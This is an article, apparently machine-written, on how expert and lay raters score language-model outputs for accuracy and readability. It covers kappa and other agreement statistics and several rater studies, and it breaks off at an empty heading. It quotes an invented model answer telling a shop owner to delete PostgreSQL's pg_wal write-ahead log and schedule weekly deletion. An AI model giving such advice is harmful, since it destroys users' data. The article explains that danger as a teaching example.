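# Expert and non-expert raters in scoring model outputs for accuracy and readability

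## What is scored, who scores it, and how agreement is measured

In human evaluation, people read and score text generated by a language model. Researchers use it to judge a model, compare one model with another, and check automated graders, which are language models that score other models' output.

Much of what models now write is technical recommendation, meaning text that tells someone what to do, or what caused a problem, in a specialised field. Examples include a fix for a failed server, a repair plan for a pump, and a suggestion about a patient's treatment. These texts are hard to evaluate because the person who needs the advice often cannot tell whether it is true. Evaluators must decide which questions to put to people trained in the field, which to put to everyone else, and how far to trust the resulting scores.

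### An example

Take an invented case. A small shop keeps its orders in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. One morning the database server stops, and the error message mentions a full disk. The owner asks a model for help and gets this answer:

> Your server stopped because its disk is full. The space has gone to old log files in the folder pg_wal, which record past activity and are no longer needed. Delete everything in that folder and restart the server. To stop this happening again, schedule a weekly job that empties the folder.

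The diagnosis is plausible, since the server may panic and shut down when the disk holding these files fills up, according to PostgreSQL's manual page *Disk Full Failure*. But the remedy is ruinous because the files are the write-ahead log, where the database records each change before making it in the main data files. The server needs that record to repair its data after a crash. People have also made this mistake without a model's advice. According to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2017), users had mistaken the folder, then named pg_xlog, for inessential logs and emptied it, "causing irrecoverable data loss", so the developers renamed it to discourage this.

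A non-expert who reads the advice sees a cause, a simple fix and a sensible precaution, all in short sentences. The advice seems reasonable because log files on most computers are disposable. A database administrator notices the folder's name and knows that it is safer to delete something else or move some of the database files to another disk. Even *pg_resetwal*, PostgreSQL's special tool for clearing the log, is meant to be used "only as a last resort", according to its documentation. The weekly job is worse, because it would repeat the damage on a healthy server. Both readers would probably score the text high for readability, but the non-expert would score it high for accuracy and the administrator would score it low.

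### Definitions

A text is accurate if what it says is true and its advice is sound by the standards of the field. Some studies call this correctness, and not all of them judge it against the same standard. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, asked physicians whether an answer to a patient's question fits current medical knowledge, which is a standard for the whole field. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), a study of service failures at Microsoft, used a standard specific to each case. It asked the engineers who had resolved each failure whether the model's suggestion was helpful and relevant compared with the actual cause or fix. The database advice fails both standards, but a guess about why a server died can follow good engineering practice and still miss the actual cause.

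Readability is how easily the intended reader can understand the text, whether or not it is true. The Microsoft researchers included that proviso in their definition. Twenty-five engineers scored the output of several GPT-3-generation models and two smaller ones, RoBERTa and CodeBERT, from 1 to 5 for readability and correctness. Every model had a higher average for readability than for correctness. RoBERTa's explanations of root causes had a median of 5 for readability and 1 for correctness, and several engineers remarked that the smaller models' suggestions were generic. The models are now outdated and the sample was small, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to noise.

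Written definitions don't always make criteria clear to raters. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues defined ten criteria for their participants, who still had trouble telling readability from fluency and found the definitions circular. A short list of clearly distinct criteria is easier to score.

A domain expert is a rater with training and practice in the field the text is about. A non-expert rater lacks that training and may be a crowd worker, a student or a member of the public. Expertise applies only within a field, so a cardiologist is a non-expert on databases. The intended reader is the kind of person the text is for, whatever their level of skill. For the advice about pg_wal, that is the shop owner, while for a note to an on-call engineer it is an expert. Domain experts therefore answer questions about accuracy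 and intended readers answer questions about readability, though they are sometimes the same people.

### Three questions about a set of scores

Studies of raters can address three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether experts agree with one another, which researchers test by giving several experts the same texts and comparing their labels. The second is whether non-experts agree with experts. Testing this requires both groups to rate the same texts, and the result bears on whether the cheaper non-experts can replace the experts. The third is whether the scores are right, which requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as a trial of a proposed fix or a later investigation that found the cause of the problem.

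Raters can agree, within a group or between groups, and still be wrong. Three shop owners could all wrongly mark the pg_wal advice "accurate". Three administrators who had learned from the same outdated manual could all misjudge another text in the same way.

### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, which is the number of texts to which two raters gave the same label, divided by the total number of texts. Statisticians write it Po, for observed agreement. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when one rater gives every text the same label. University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes, illustrates this with made-up data on 100 subjects. Observer A answers "no" for 80 of them. Observers B and C each match A on 80 subjects, even though C answers "no" every time. Similarly, a non-expert who marks every recommendation "accurate" without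 reading any of them will match a perfect expert 90 percent of the time if the model is right 90 percent of the time.

Real expert panels have the same problem. The York notes describe a 1990 review in which a panel judged whether past caesarean sections had been appropriate, and pairs of panel members agreed on between 60 and 82.5 percent of cases. If each member had called 80 percent of the operations appropriate, chance alone would have produced 68 percent agreement. The published figures can't be interpreted without knowing what share of the operations each member called appropriate.

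Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce, written Pe:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 no better than chance, and a negative value worse than chance. In the York data, observer B has a kappa of 0.37 with observer A, and observer C has a kappa of 0.

Versions of kappa differ in how they calculate Pe, the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's version, for two raters, calculates it from how often each rater used each label. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, explains that Fleiss's version uses the pooled labels of all the raters and works for any fixed number of ratings per text. Randolph's version ignores which labels the raters used and sets Pe to one divided by the number of categories, which is 0.5 for a choice between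 "accurate" and "inaccurate".

The choice matters a lot. Suppose two experts judge 100 recommendations from a good model, then 100 from a set in which about half are bad.

| | Good model | Half bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "accurate" | 88 | 45 |
| Both say "inaccurate" | 2 | 45 |
| Only expert 1 says "accurate" | 5 | 5 |
| Only expert 2 says "accurate" | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement (Po) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
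| Chance agreement (Pe), Cohen | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two experts disagree on ten texts in each set. With the good model, each expert says "accurate" 93 times and "inaccurate" 7 times. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 of the texts, so chance agreement (Pe) is 0.87 and Cohen's kappa is 0.03 / 0.13, about 0.23. With the half-bad set, each expert uses each label 50 times, so Pe drops to 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. Fleiss's version gives the same values here because the two experts used each label as often as each other. On a popular verbal scale, which the York notes reproduce but warn is only a guide, the experts' agreement would be "fair" for the good model and "good" for the half-bad set.

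### Why good models produce low kappas

As a model improves, experts label fewer of its outputs "inaccurate". When nearly all the labels are the same, the agreement expected by chance (Pe) approaches 1. The gap between Pe and perfect agreement is then so small that a few disagreements can greatly lower chance-corrected agreement.

The University of York notes derive the size of the effect. Let e be the share of texts that are really inaccurate and q the probability that a rater judges a text correctly. If two raters err independently, the expected kappa is

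e(1 − e) / [e(1 − e) + q(1 − q) / (1 − 2q)²]

If each rater judges a text correctly with probability q = 0.95, the raters agree on 90.5 percent of texts whatever the model's quality. Cohen's kappa, however, is 0.81 when 50 percent of the texts are inaccurate, 0.61 at 10 percent, 0.45 at 5 percent and 0.25 at 2 percent. The derivation rests on the assumption, described in the notes as very strong, that raters are equally good at spotting accurate and inaccurate texts. Real errors vary in how easy they are to see, so these figures are only illustrative.

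Published studies regularly show kappa falling well below raw agreement when most items get the same rating. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automated extraction of legal reasoning, raters gave the form of the summaries identical scores 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11 because one score made up almost all the ratings. Scores for legal language varied more, and kappa was at least 0.64. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models labeled 62,096 responses and agreed on 97 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.60 for a label that applied to about 5 percent. In Wu, Balloccu and colleagues' *Are Experts Needed?* (2023), kappa among therapists fell almost to zero when a better model replaced a worse one.

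Rare errors also make kappa imprecise. By the approximate formula in the York notes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the good model's kappa of 0.23, from 100 texts, is about −0.22 to 0.68, compared with 0.68 to 0.92 for the half-bad set. The good model's interval is so wide that its kappa alone is little evidence of how well the raters agree.

Statisticians disagree about whether the low value is a flaw in the measure, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) sets out the dispute. Gwet objects that Cohen's and Fleiss's versions estimate chance agreement from all the ratings, as if raters had assigned every one at random. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, calculates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.89 for the good model in the table. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach on any measure when the subjects are nearly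 all alike.

For technical recommendations, Kraemer's side has a strong point. At least one expert called 12 of the good model's texts inaccurate, but both did so for only 2 of them, and those 12 may include another case like pg_wal. Randolph's 0.80 is a fair summary of how often the experts gave the same label, but it hides how little they agreed on which texts were inaccurate. Cohen's 0.23 shows this but makes two careful raters look careless. Researchers can report the four counts along with whichever coefficient they prefer. It also helps to check which version of kappa a study used before comparing it with another. Bologna and colleagues reported Randolph's kappa, which they said better captures agreement among experts, so their figures are not comparable with a Fleiss's kappa from another study.

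On a rating scale, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa accounts for this by giving partial credit for near misses, and the analyst chooses how much. In the York notes, a general practitioner and a health visitor rated the health of 366 patients on four levels. Their kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 when the penalty was proportional to the distance between ratings, and 0.35 when it was proportional to the square of that distance. A rank correlation shows whether two raters put the texts in the same order, even if one scores everything a point lower. An intraclass correlation, which is calculated from variance components, gives the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from the raters or noise.

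### Agreement and validity

All these coefficients measure reliability, or consistency. They don't measure validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, explains reliability with the example of a thermometer whose repeated readings vary by 0.1 degrees, which is more reliable than one whose readings vary by 0.4. The more reliable thermometer could still read three degrees too high every time.

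Reliability limits validity. When two experts split on whether a text is accurate, one of them is wrong, so the ten splits in the table guarantee at least ten wrong labels out of 200. On the other 90 texts, both experts could be right or both could be wrong. In this sense, reliability is what Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, call a prerequisite for demonstrating validity. James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. If the instructions said to mark a text "accurate" whenever it names a cause and a fix, every rater would pass the database example.

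*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compares raters' consistency with their validity, though its raters were language models. Their ratings of different symptoms were highly consistent, with a median Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1) of 0.91, but the correlation between this consistency and validity across raters was 0.02. A model can form one overall impression of a patient, right or wrong, and rate every symptom to match it. Stability was more informative than internal consistency, as raters whose scores changed little when the researchers reworded the task tended to be more valid, with a correlation of 0.71. Human raters may behave differently, but fluent text also leaves an overall impression, which could influence their scores in the same way.

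Some recommendations can be checked against outside evidence. An engineer can try the pg_wal advice on a copy of the server, and the Microsoft engineers already knew what had caused their failures. For a treatment suggestion that no doctor followed, there may be nothing to check against. The experts' judgement is then the standard, and "accuracy" in the results means what that panel judged to be accurate.

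## What non-experts can and cannot judge

Experts' time is scarce and expensive, so an evaluation should use it only for questions that other people can't answer. To identify those questions, researchers have compared experts' and non-experts' scores for the same texts. Most of these comparisons are small and concern medicine or counselling. Non-experts judged whether an answer was valid in some studies and only whether it seemed trustworthy in others, and in one study the researchers didn't ask them about accuracy.

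### Wrong answers that read well

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, an online service where registered doctors reply. GPT-3, a model now several generations old, answered each question, and four physicians judged whether its answers were accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Answers with no "no" and at most two "maybes" counted as high accuracy, and the other 44 percent as low accuracy. The researchers then assembled a pool of 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 answers written by doctors. In each of three experiments, about 100 lay participants rated ten answers apiece.

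In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right 50 to 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source.

| Average lay rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
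| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants voted "not valid" on low-accuracy answers 13 percent of the time and on high-accuracy answers 5 percent of the time, so a single vote helps only a little in finding bad answers. The doctors' answers came last on every measure, probably partly because of their style. The examples in the paper include hurried notes with typing errors, and participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than either kind of AI answer.

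In the third experiment, each participant was told that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of their real source. The label made little difference to most ratings. Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more under the "doctor" label, but it had no detectable effect on their trust in the low-accuracy ones. Physicians reacted more strongly to the source. Three of the original four, who knew which answers were the model's, scored those answers significantly lower for accuracy than the doctors' answers. Six other physicians, who didn't know, showed no significant preference.

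The physicians' reaction casts some doubt on the study's accuracy labels. The four who sorted the answers into high and low accuracy knew that a machine had written them, and may have marked some down for that reason. However, the informed and uninformed physicians were different people, so knowing the source may not explain the whole gap between the two groups. An answer could also be placed in the low-accuracy group on three "maybes", without any physician calling it wrong. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a summary of the project, mentions participants' "high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice". But the physicians had rated accuracy, completeness and strength, not harm, and the participants only imagined being the patients.

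Trust does not match accuracy with newer models either. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from three 2025 models to 30 questions from a medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Average rating | ChatGPT 5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
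| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness (laypeople) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Clear steps to take (laypeople) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding (laypeople) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians' accuracy scores for the models spanned half a point, while the laypeople's trust scores spanned 0.15 points. The laypeople still noticed differences between the models. Their scores for clear steps put the models in the same order as the physicians' scores for completeness, and they found the most complete model the hardest to understand. Their trust scores barely differed, perhaps because the instructions defined trustworthiness as sounding reliable and believable, which nearly all the answers did. The researchers capped the length of Claude's answers but left the other two models on their default settings,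 which may have affected the completeness scores.

The researchers also checked, for each model, whether laypeople put more trust in the answers that physicians found more accurate. The correlation was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT, which had the highest accuracy scores. Because of noise, each group's average scores had a reliability of only about 0.5, which would limit the correlation to roughly 0.5 even if both groups were responding to the same thing. Gemini's correlation is close to that limit, while ChatGPT's is far below it. With only 30 questions, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for ChatGPT runs from about −0.33 to 0.39.

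### Whether a reply fits the conversation

Medical accuracy depends on facts that aren't in the text. Non-experts should do better when everything they need is on the page, and Wu and colleagues tested such a case using reflections, the short replies in which a therapist restates what a client has just said. Nine experts in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, and nine laypeople read excerpts from 15 real sessions. Each excerpt came with the real therapist's reply and about seven replies by GPT-2 or nine by GPT-3, in shuffled order. Three people from each group judged whether each reply was coherent with the conversation.

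| | GPT-2 stage | GPT-3 stage |
|---|---|---|
| Model's replies marked coherent by laypeople | 41% | 65% |
| Model's replies marked coherent by experts | 38% | 82% |
| Fleiss's kappa, laypeople | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Fleiss's kappa, experts | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Randolph's kappa, laypeople | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Randolph's kappa, experts | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between lay and expert scores | 0.74 | 0.44 |
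| Real therapists' replies marked coherent by laypeople | 84% | 60% |
| Real therapists' replies marked coherent by experts | 82% | 73% |

The experts' Fleiss's kappa collapsed because most of their labels were now the same, while their Randolph's kappa hardly changed.

The fall in the correlation between lay and expert ratings is harder to interpret. Reiter, who co-wrote the study, takes this as a sign in his blog post *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* that lay evaluation becomes less useful as models improve, perhaps because the remaining problems are more subtle or because fluent text misleads people. In an evaluation of weather forecasts that he and colleagues ran in 2009, lay and expert ratings had differed little. But a correlation also shrinks when there is less variation to explain, and the experts passed most of GPT-3's replies. They also often disagreed about which ones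 to fail. When at least one expert marked a reply incoherent, a second did so 75 percent of the time for GPT-2 but 25 percent of the time for GPT-3, so laypeople had little expert consensus to match.

When the two groups disagreed about GPT-3, the laypeople were stricter. They applied the label "parroting", meaning unnatural repetition of the conversation, 19 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the experts. Therapists repeat a client's words on purpose, so some of what laypeople saw as a fault was probably good practice. Lack of training can therefore make raters too harsh as well as too lenient.

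The last two rows of the table show a contrast effect. The real therapists' replies were the same 15 texts in both stages, yet both groups judged them more harshly when they appeared among GPT-3's replies, though only the laypeople's shift was statistically significant. One layperson accepted a therapist's reply in the first stage and called the same reply parroting in the second. The evidence is thin because 15 replies with three raters each give only 45 labels per group per stage. Everyone also rated the GPT-2 batches first, so practice or fatigue could have contributed. Still, evaluators would be unwise to compare lay scores across batches that contain different models' output. Including a few identical texts in every batch would at least reveal a shift.

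Non-experts often missed a visible fault in replies from a 2026 model. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, to see how often it endorsed the writer's view of events, for instance by agreeing about who was to blame. Two clinically trained raters coded 60 replies, and 94 laypeople rated those 60 and 30 more, with about three people rating each reply. By majority vote, the laypeople found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked (60 percent; 95 percent confidence interval 42 to 75 percent). They found 86 percent of the instances of soothing, but also saw soothing in 41 percent of the cases where both trained raters had marked it absent.

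Laypeople's general ratings did not reflect differences in endorsement. The model replied to each post once with no role, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Two automated graders scored the full set of nearly 9,000 replies and found that the friend endorsed more than the therapist did, but laypeople rated the two as about equally helpful. The expert standard was also weak here, since the trained raters' kappa was only 0.40 for endorsement, compared with 0.80 for soothing. Even so, the result qualifies the idea that non-experts can judge anything they can see in the text, because they also need to know what to look for, which usually takes instruction and practice.

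### Which answer is better, and what is wrong with it

Raters may agree on which of two answers is better without agreeing on what is wrong with either. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared answers by ChatGPT 3.5 and by physicians to 70 questions about medication that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover in 2023. Three evaluators read both answers to each question. The "beginner" had one year of professional experience, the "advanced" evaluator four, and the "expert", a specialist in clinical pharmacology, 23.

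| | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a factual error in the chatbot's answer | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Found a factual error in the physicians' answer | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.943 for which answer was better but only 0.486 for whether an answer contained an error. An evaluator could therefore have relied on any one of the three raters to choose the better answer, but their estimates of how often the chatbot was wrong ranged from a third of the time to more than half.

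However, the alpha of 0.943 is less impressive than it looks. One can reproduce it from the published counts by coding the choices as "answer A" or "answer B", the random labels that the evaluators saw, and assuming that the three votes for the chatbot fell on different questions. Coding the same choices as "physician" or "chatbot" gives an alpha of about −0.01, because almost every label is then identical. The choice was also easy. The chatbot's answers were typically more than twice as long as the physicians', and the blinding failed, since the evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers as AI-written in at least 69 of 70 cases.

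The expert found the most errors, which fits the researchers' claim that error detection reflected expertise, but the advanced evaluator found fewer errors in the chatbot's answers than the beginner did. With only one person at each level, the study can't show whether the expert found more because of 23 years of practice or a stricter temperament. The evaluators' comments also show that they sometimes counted missing information as an error, so they may have disagreed partly about what counts as one. All three were physicians and co-authors of the paper, so the study compares doctors with different amounts of training and can't show which errors a patient would have caught.

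A non-expert with the right document could have caught some of the chatbot's errors. In one answer, ChatGPT described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller, which a careful non-expert could have caught by checking the package leaflet. Another answer recommended monitoring direct oral anticoagulants, a class of blood thinners, with a test that suits only an older class. A non-expert would have to suspect that the test might be wrong before they could catch this error.

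### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

In *Assessing ChatGPT Ability to Answer Frequently Asked Questions About Essential Tremor*, Sorrentino, Canoro and colleagues (2024) put ten common questions about essential tremor, a condition that typically makes the hands shake, to ChatGPT 3.5. Five neurologists or neurologists in training and 15 of their friends and relatives scored the answers from 1 to 5. The median scores were 4 or 5 in both groups, and none of the tests comparing the groups found a significant difference, but these results are easy to misread.

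The researchers asked only the professionals to rate accuracy. Laypeople rated clarity, relevance, comprehensiveness and overall value, so the study does not show whether they can replace neurologists in judging accuracy. At least one professional rated accuracy negatively for seven of the ten answers.

Even on the shared criteria, the tests don't show that the groups agreed. Each test compared 5 scores with 15, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference. For example, when the groups rated the comprehensiveness of the answer about slowing the condition's progression, the laypeople's median was 5, and the middle half of their scores were all 5. The professionals' median was 4, and the middle half of their scores covered a range of 3 on a scale with a full range of 4. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.119).

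More raters would not have solved the whole problem. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to score higher than the other, so disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, if 15 laypeople all gave an answer 4 and five professionals gave it 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5, the p-value would be about 0.4, even though no professional gave it a 4.

To show that two averages are close, researchers have to decide in advance how big a difference would matter and then test whether the real difference is smaller. Chi and colleagues did this for the helpfulness of the friend's and therapist's replies, with a limit of half a point. To justify replacing experts, non-experts must also pick out the same texts as good or bad, which can be measured with a correlation or a weighted kappa.

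The comprehensiveness scores in the tremor study also suggest that laypeople are weakest at judging whether an answer is complete. At least three quarters of them gave a 4 or 5 to nine of the ten answers, whereas the same share of professionals did so for only two. The researchers asked raters whether an answer included nearly all the information they would expect. But they had deliberately chosen laypeople with no formal exposure to information about the condition, who would have had little idea what to expect.

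### Earlier evidence from translation and summarisation

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation ran into the same difficulties before chatbots were common. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, describes a 2010 study in which Gillick and Liu found that crowd workers judged the linguistic quality of summaries better than the content. In translation, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a project covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine output higher scores than professional translators did and corrected very little of it. Careful reading mattered as well as specialist knowledge. In *LongEval* (2023), crowd workers were right 62 percent of the time on a yes-or-no test of spotting planted errors in summaries, while freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90 percent of the time. Agreement among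 crowd workers was a poor guide to their quality. In *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Zhang, Mille and colleagues screened 200 crowd workers and kept the 12 who passed a qualification test and finished a long rating task. On that task, the 12 agreed with each other more than three researchers did, but their judgements matched those of experts less well than hoped, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the workers needed more training in correctness.

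### What averaging removes

If single non-experts are unreliable, the obvious remedy is to use many of them and average their scores. Whether this works depends on the kind of error they make. A non-expert's score for the accuracy of a text can be written as

score = accuracy + shared pull + individual error

Individual error comes from lapses of attention, moods and personal quirks. It raises some raters' scores and lowers others', so averaging tends to cancel it out. If individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of s, they give the average of n raters a standard error of s/√n, so a hundred raters cut this error to a tenth of a single rater's. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the raters share, such as a liking for fluent and confident text.

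If writing style raises non-experts' accuracy scores by the same amount for every text, it doesn't affect a comparison between models. It can distort the comparison when one model writes more persuasively than the other. Suppose model A's true accuracy is 3.2 and its style adds 1.0 to non-experts' scores, while model B's true accuracy is 3.6 and its style adds 0.4. With enough raters, the non-experts' averages approach 4.2 for A and 4.0 for B, so the less accurate model scores higher. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, A scores higher about two times in three with ten raters per model, and practically every time with 1,000. The larger sample also narrows the confidence intervals, which makes the wrong ranking look well established.

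*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) provides some direct evidence that surface features sway evaluators. Evaluators tended to treat an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and sometimes missed factual errors while doing so.

Data from Shekar and colleagues show that a larger crowd might not help much. Participants called the low-accuracy answers valid 87 percent of the time on average. With an average that high, a majority can have rejected at most about 26 percent of those answers, even if everyone accepted all the others. A majority vote among any number of similar people would therefore pass at least roughly three quarters of the low-accuracy answers.

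In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021), crowd workers and professional translators scored the same Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6. Each of the 2,000 segments had two human and eight machine versions. The professionals gave the human versions averages of 4.34 and 4.29 and the best machine version 4.03. The crowd workers gave the human versions 5.09 and 5.03 and the best machine version 5.11. Averaging over 2,000 segments should have removed most of the random error, yet the crowd workers' scores didn't show the professionals' preference for the human versions. The crowd did better on English-to-German, where it ranked two of the three human versions first and second.

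Averaging lay scores still helps when individual error is the main problem. In the study by Chi and colleagues, individual laypeople's ratings of endorsement had a reliability of only 0.08. The average of about three laypeople's ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.41 with the trained raters' average, close to the 0.40 among the trained raters. But the same laypeople's majority vote missed 12 of the 30 clear instances. Evaluators can't tell from lay scores alone how much of the remaining error is shared, so they need experts to score some of the same texts. The expert scores also give them a basis for correcting the lay scores.

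### Assigning questions to raters

These results suggest assigning each question according to what a rater would have to know that isn't on the page. A trained non-expert can answer questions that require no such knowledge. If a question does require it, but an expert can write it down once, a non-expert can apply it to many texts. The remaining questions need a domain expert.

The second case, in which non-experts check answers against a reference, is the most useful. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, two authors marked GPT-4o's answers as correct or incorrect using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88) and judged that reliable marking was feasible without specialised legal expertise. No lawyers marked the same answers, so the study doesn't show whether experts would have agreed with them. A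 model may also give a sound answer that the reference doesn't cover, which a non-expert would tend to mark wrong, so raters need the option of passing such cases to an expert.

The shop owner can tell that the advice to delete the files in pg_wal addresses the crash, fits the error message about a full disk, and is easy to follow. Judging whether the files are safe to delete takes a database administrator, or someone with the relevant page of PostgreSQL's documentation. The missing warning is even harder to catch, because nothing in the text draws attention to it. An administrator could list in advance the warnings that any advice about a full database disk should contain, such as never to delete write-ahead log files by hand, and the shop owner could then check whether the answer includes each one.

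Non-experts do best with simple questions. When Wu and colleagues asked raters to judge GPT-2 replies, both experts and laypeople agreed less often on what kind of fault a reply had than on whether it had one. Even when a layperson marked a reply as contradicting the conversation, a second layperson agreed only 34 percent of the time. Among experts, the figure was 24 percent. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each fault, with examples, is likely to work better than offering a list of labels.

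| Question about the text | Who can answer it | With what aid |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contradict the supplied source? | A non-expert with practice in close reading, or an expert if the source is itself technical | The source with the relevant passages marked, and examples of contradictions |
| Is it off topic? | A non-expert | The full question or conversation, and a note on anything normal in the field that might look odd |
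| Is it unclear? | The intended reader | A small task, such as stating what to do next |
| Is it technically wrong? | A domain expert, or a non-expert where a reliable reference exists | For the expert, the details of the case; for the non-expert, a reference answer and a way to pass on cases it doesn't cover |
| Does it omit a needed warning? | A domain expert decides which warnings are needed, and a non-expert can check for them | The expert's list of warnings for that type of problem |
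| Is it unsafe to follow? | A domain expert | The reader's circumstances, and a trial on a copy or test system where possible |

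## Choosing the raters

Domain experts differ in how much they know about the text they rate. They may have general training in the field, experience in the exact speciality, or first-hand knowledge of the case.

A rater with general database training can judge the advice about pg_wal, because database administrators learn early not to delete a write-ahead log by hand. If the answer had instead recommended changing a PostgreSQL setting so that the server keeps fewer log files, an administrator who works with PostgreSQL every day would know whether the setting has that effect, but one who works with another database might not. Neither could tell from the text why the files had piled up on this server. Only someone who had investigated the crash would know if, for example, a backup job had stopped copying them weeks earlier.

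Raters with general training in a field are suited to questions about standard practice, such as those Bologna and colleagues put to the six physicians they hired. Experience in the speciality should help when the answer depends on details that others in the field rarely meet, though matching physicians to their speciality had no detectable effect in HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Claims about a particular event, such as what caused a failure or why a repair didn't hold, need a rater with first-hand knowledge of it.

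### Asking the engineers who fixed the failure

*Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* used raters with first-hand knowledge of the incidents. The researchers trained six models on past incidents in Microsoft's cloud services. They then gave each model the title and summary of a new incident, written when an engineer or customer first reported it, and had it suggest a root cause and a mitigation (a step to get the service working again). The incident owners, the engineers who had found the cause and fixed the problem, judged the suggestions, because even experts struggle to evaluate incidents they did not help resolve.

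The researchers contacted the owners of 50 incidents, all chosen from the previous two months so that the owners would remember them. Twenty-five responded, and the researchers interviewed each for 20 to 30 minutes. The table gives the mean scores out of 5, with medians in brackets.

| Model | Root cause: correctness | Root cause: readability | Mitigation: correctness | Mitigation: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
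| RoBERTa | 1.56 (1) | 3.56 (5) | 1.60 (1) | 2.88 (2) |
| CodeBERT | 1.72 (1) | 3.68 (5) | 1.52 (1) | 3.04 (4) |
| Curie | 2.40 (2) | 3.08 (4) | 2.28 (2) | 2.52 (2) |
| Codex | 2.40 (2) | 3.52 (4) | 2.28 (1) | 2.80 (3) |
| Davinci | 2.88 (3) | 3.56 (5) | 3.04 (3) | 3.52 (4) |
| Code-davinci-002 | 2.56 (2) | 3.80 (4) | 3.16 (3) | 4.08 (4) |

The best of the last four models, all from OpenAI, averaged about 3 for correctness, the middle of the scale. At the end of the interview, the owners rated how useful language models were for resolving incidents, and 19 of 27 gave a 3 or higher. The researchers don't explain why this count is 27 rather than 25. The means in the table are all multiples of 1/25, so they are consistent with 25 owners.

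The owners gave RoBERTa a much lower correctness score than Code-davinci-002, a difference that automated scoring had missed. RoBERTa's root causes scored 4.21 on BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with the recorded cause, and Code-davinci-002's scored 4.24. RoBERTa produced only 160 different root causes for 2,621 test incidents, and four different mitigations for 1,780. Its root causes still scored almost the same on BLEU-4 because a stock phrase such as "There is a bug in the code" shares words with many real explanations.

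Any engineer could have recognised a stock phrase, but first-hand knowledge mattered more when a suggestion was specific and surprising. One owner was impressed that a model had found a root cause that the engineers had identified only in the review after the incident. An outside expert might have dismissed that suggestion as a guess.

### Problems with the design

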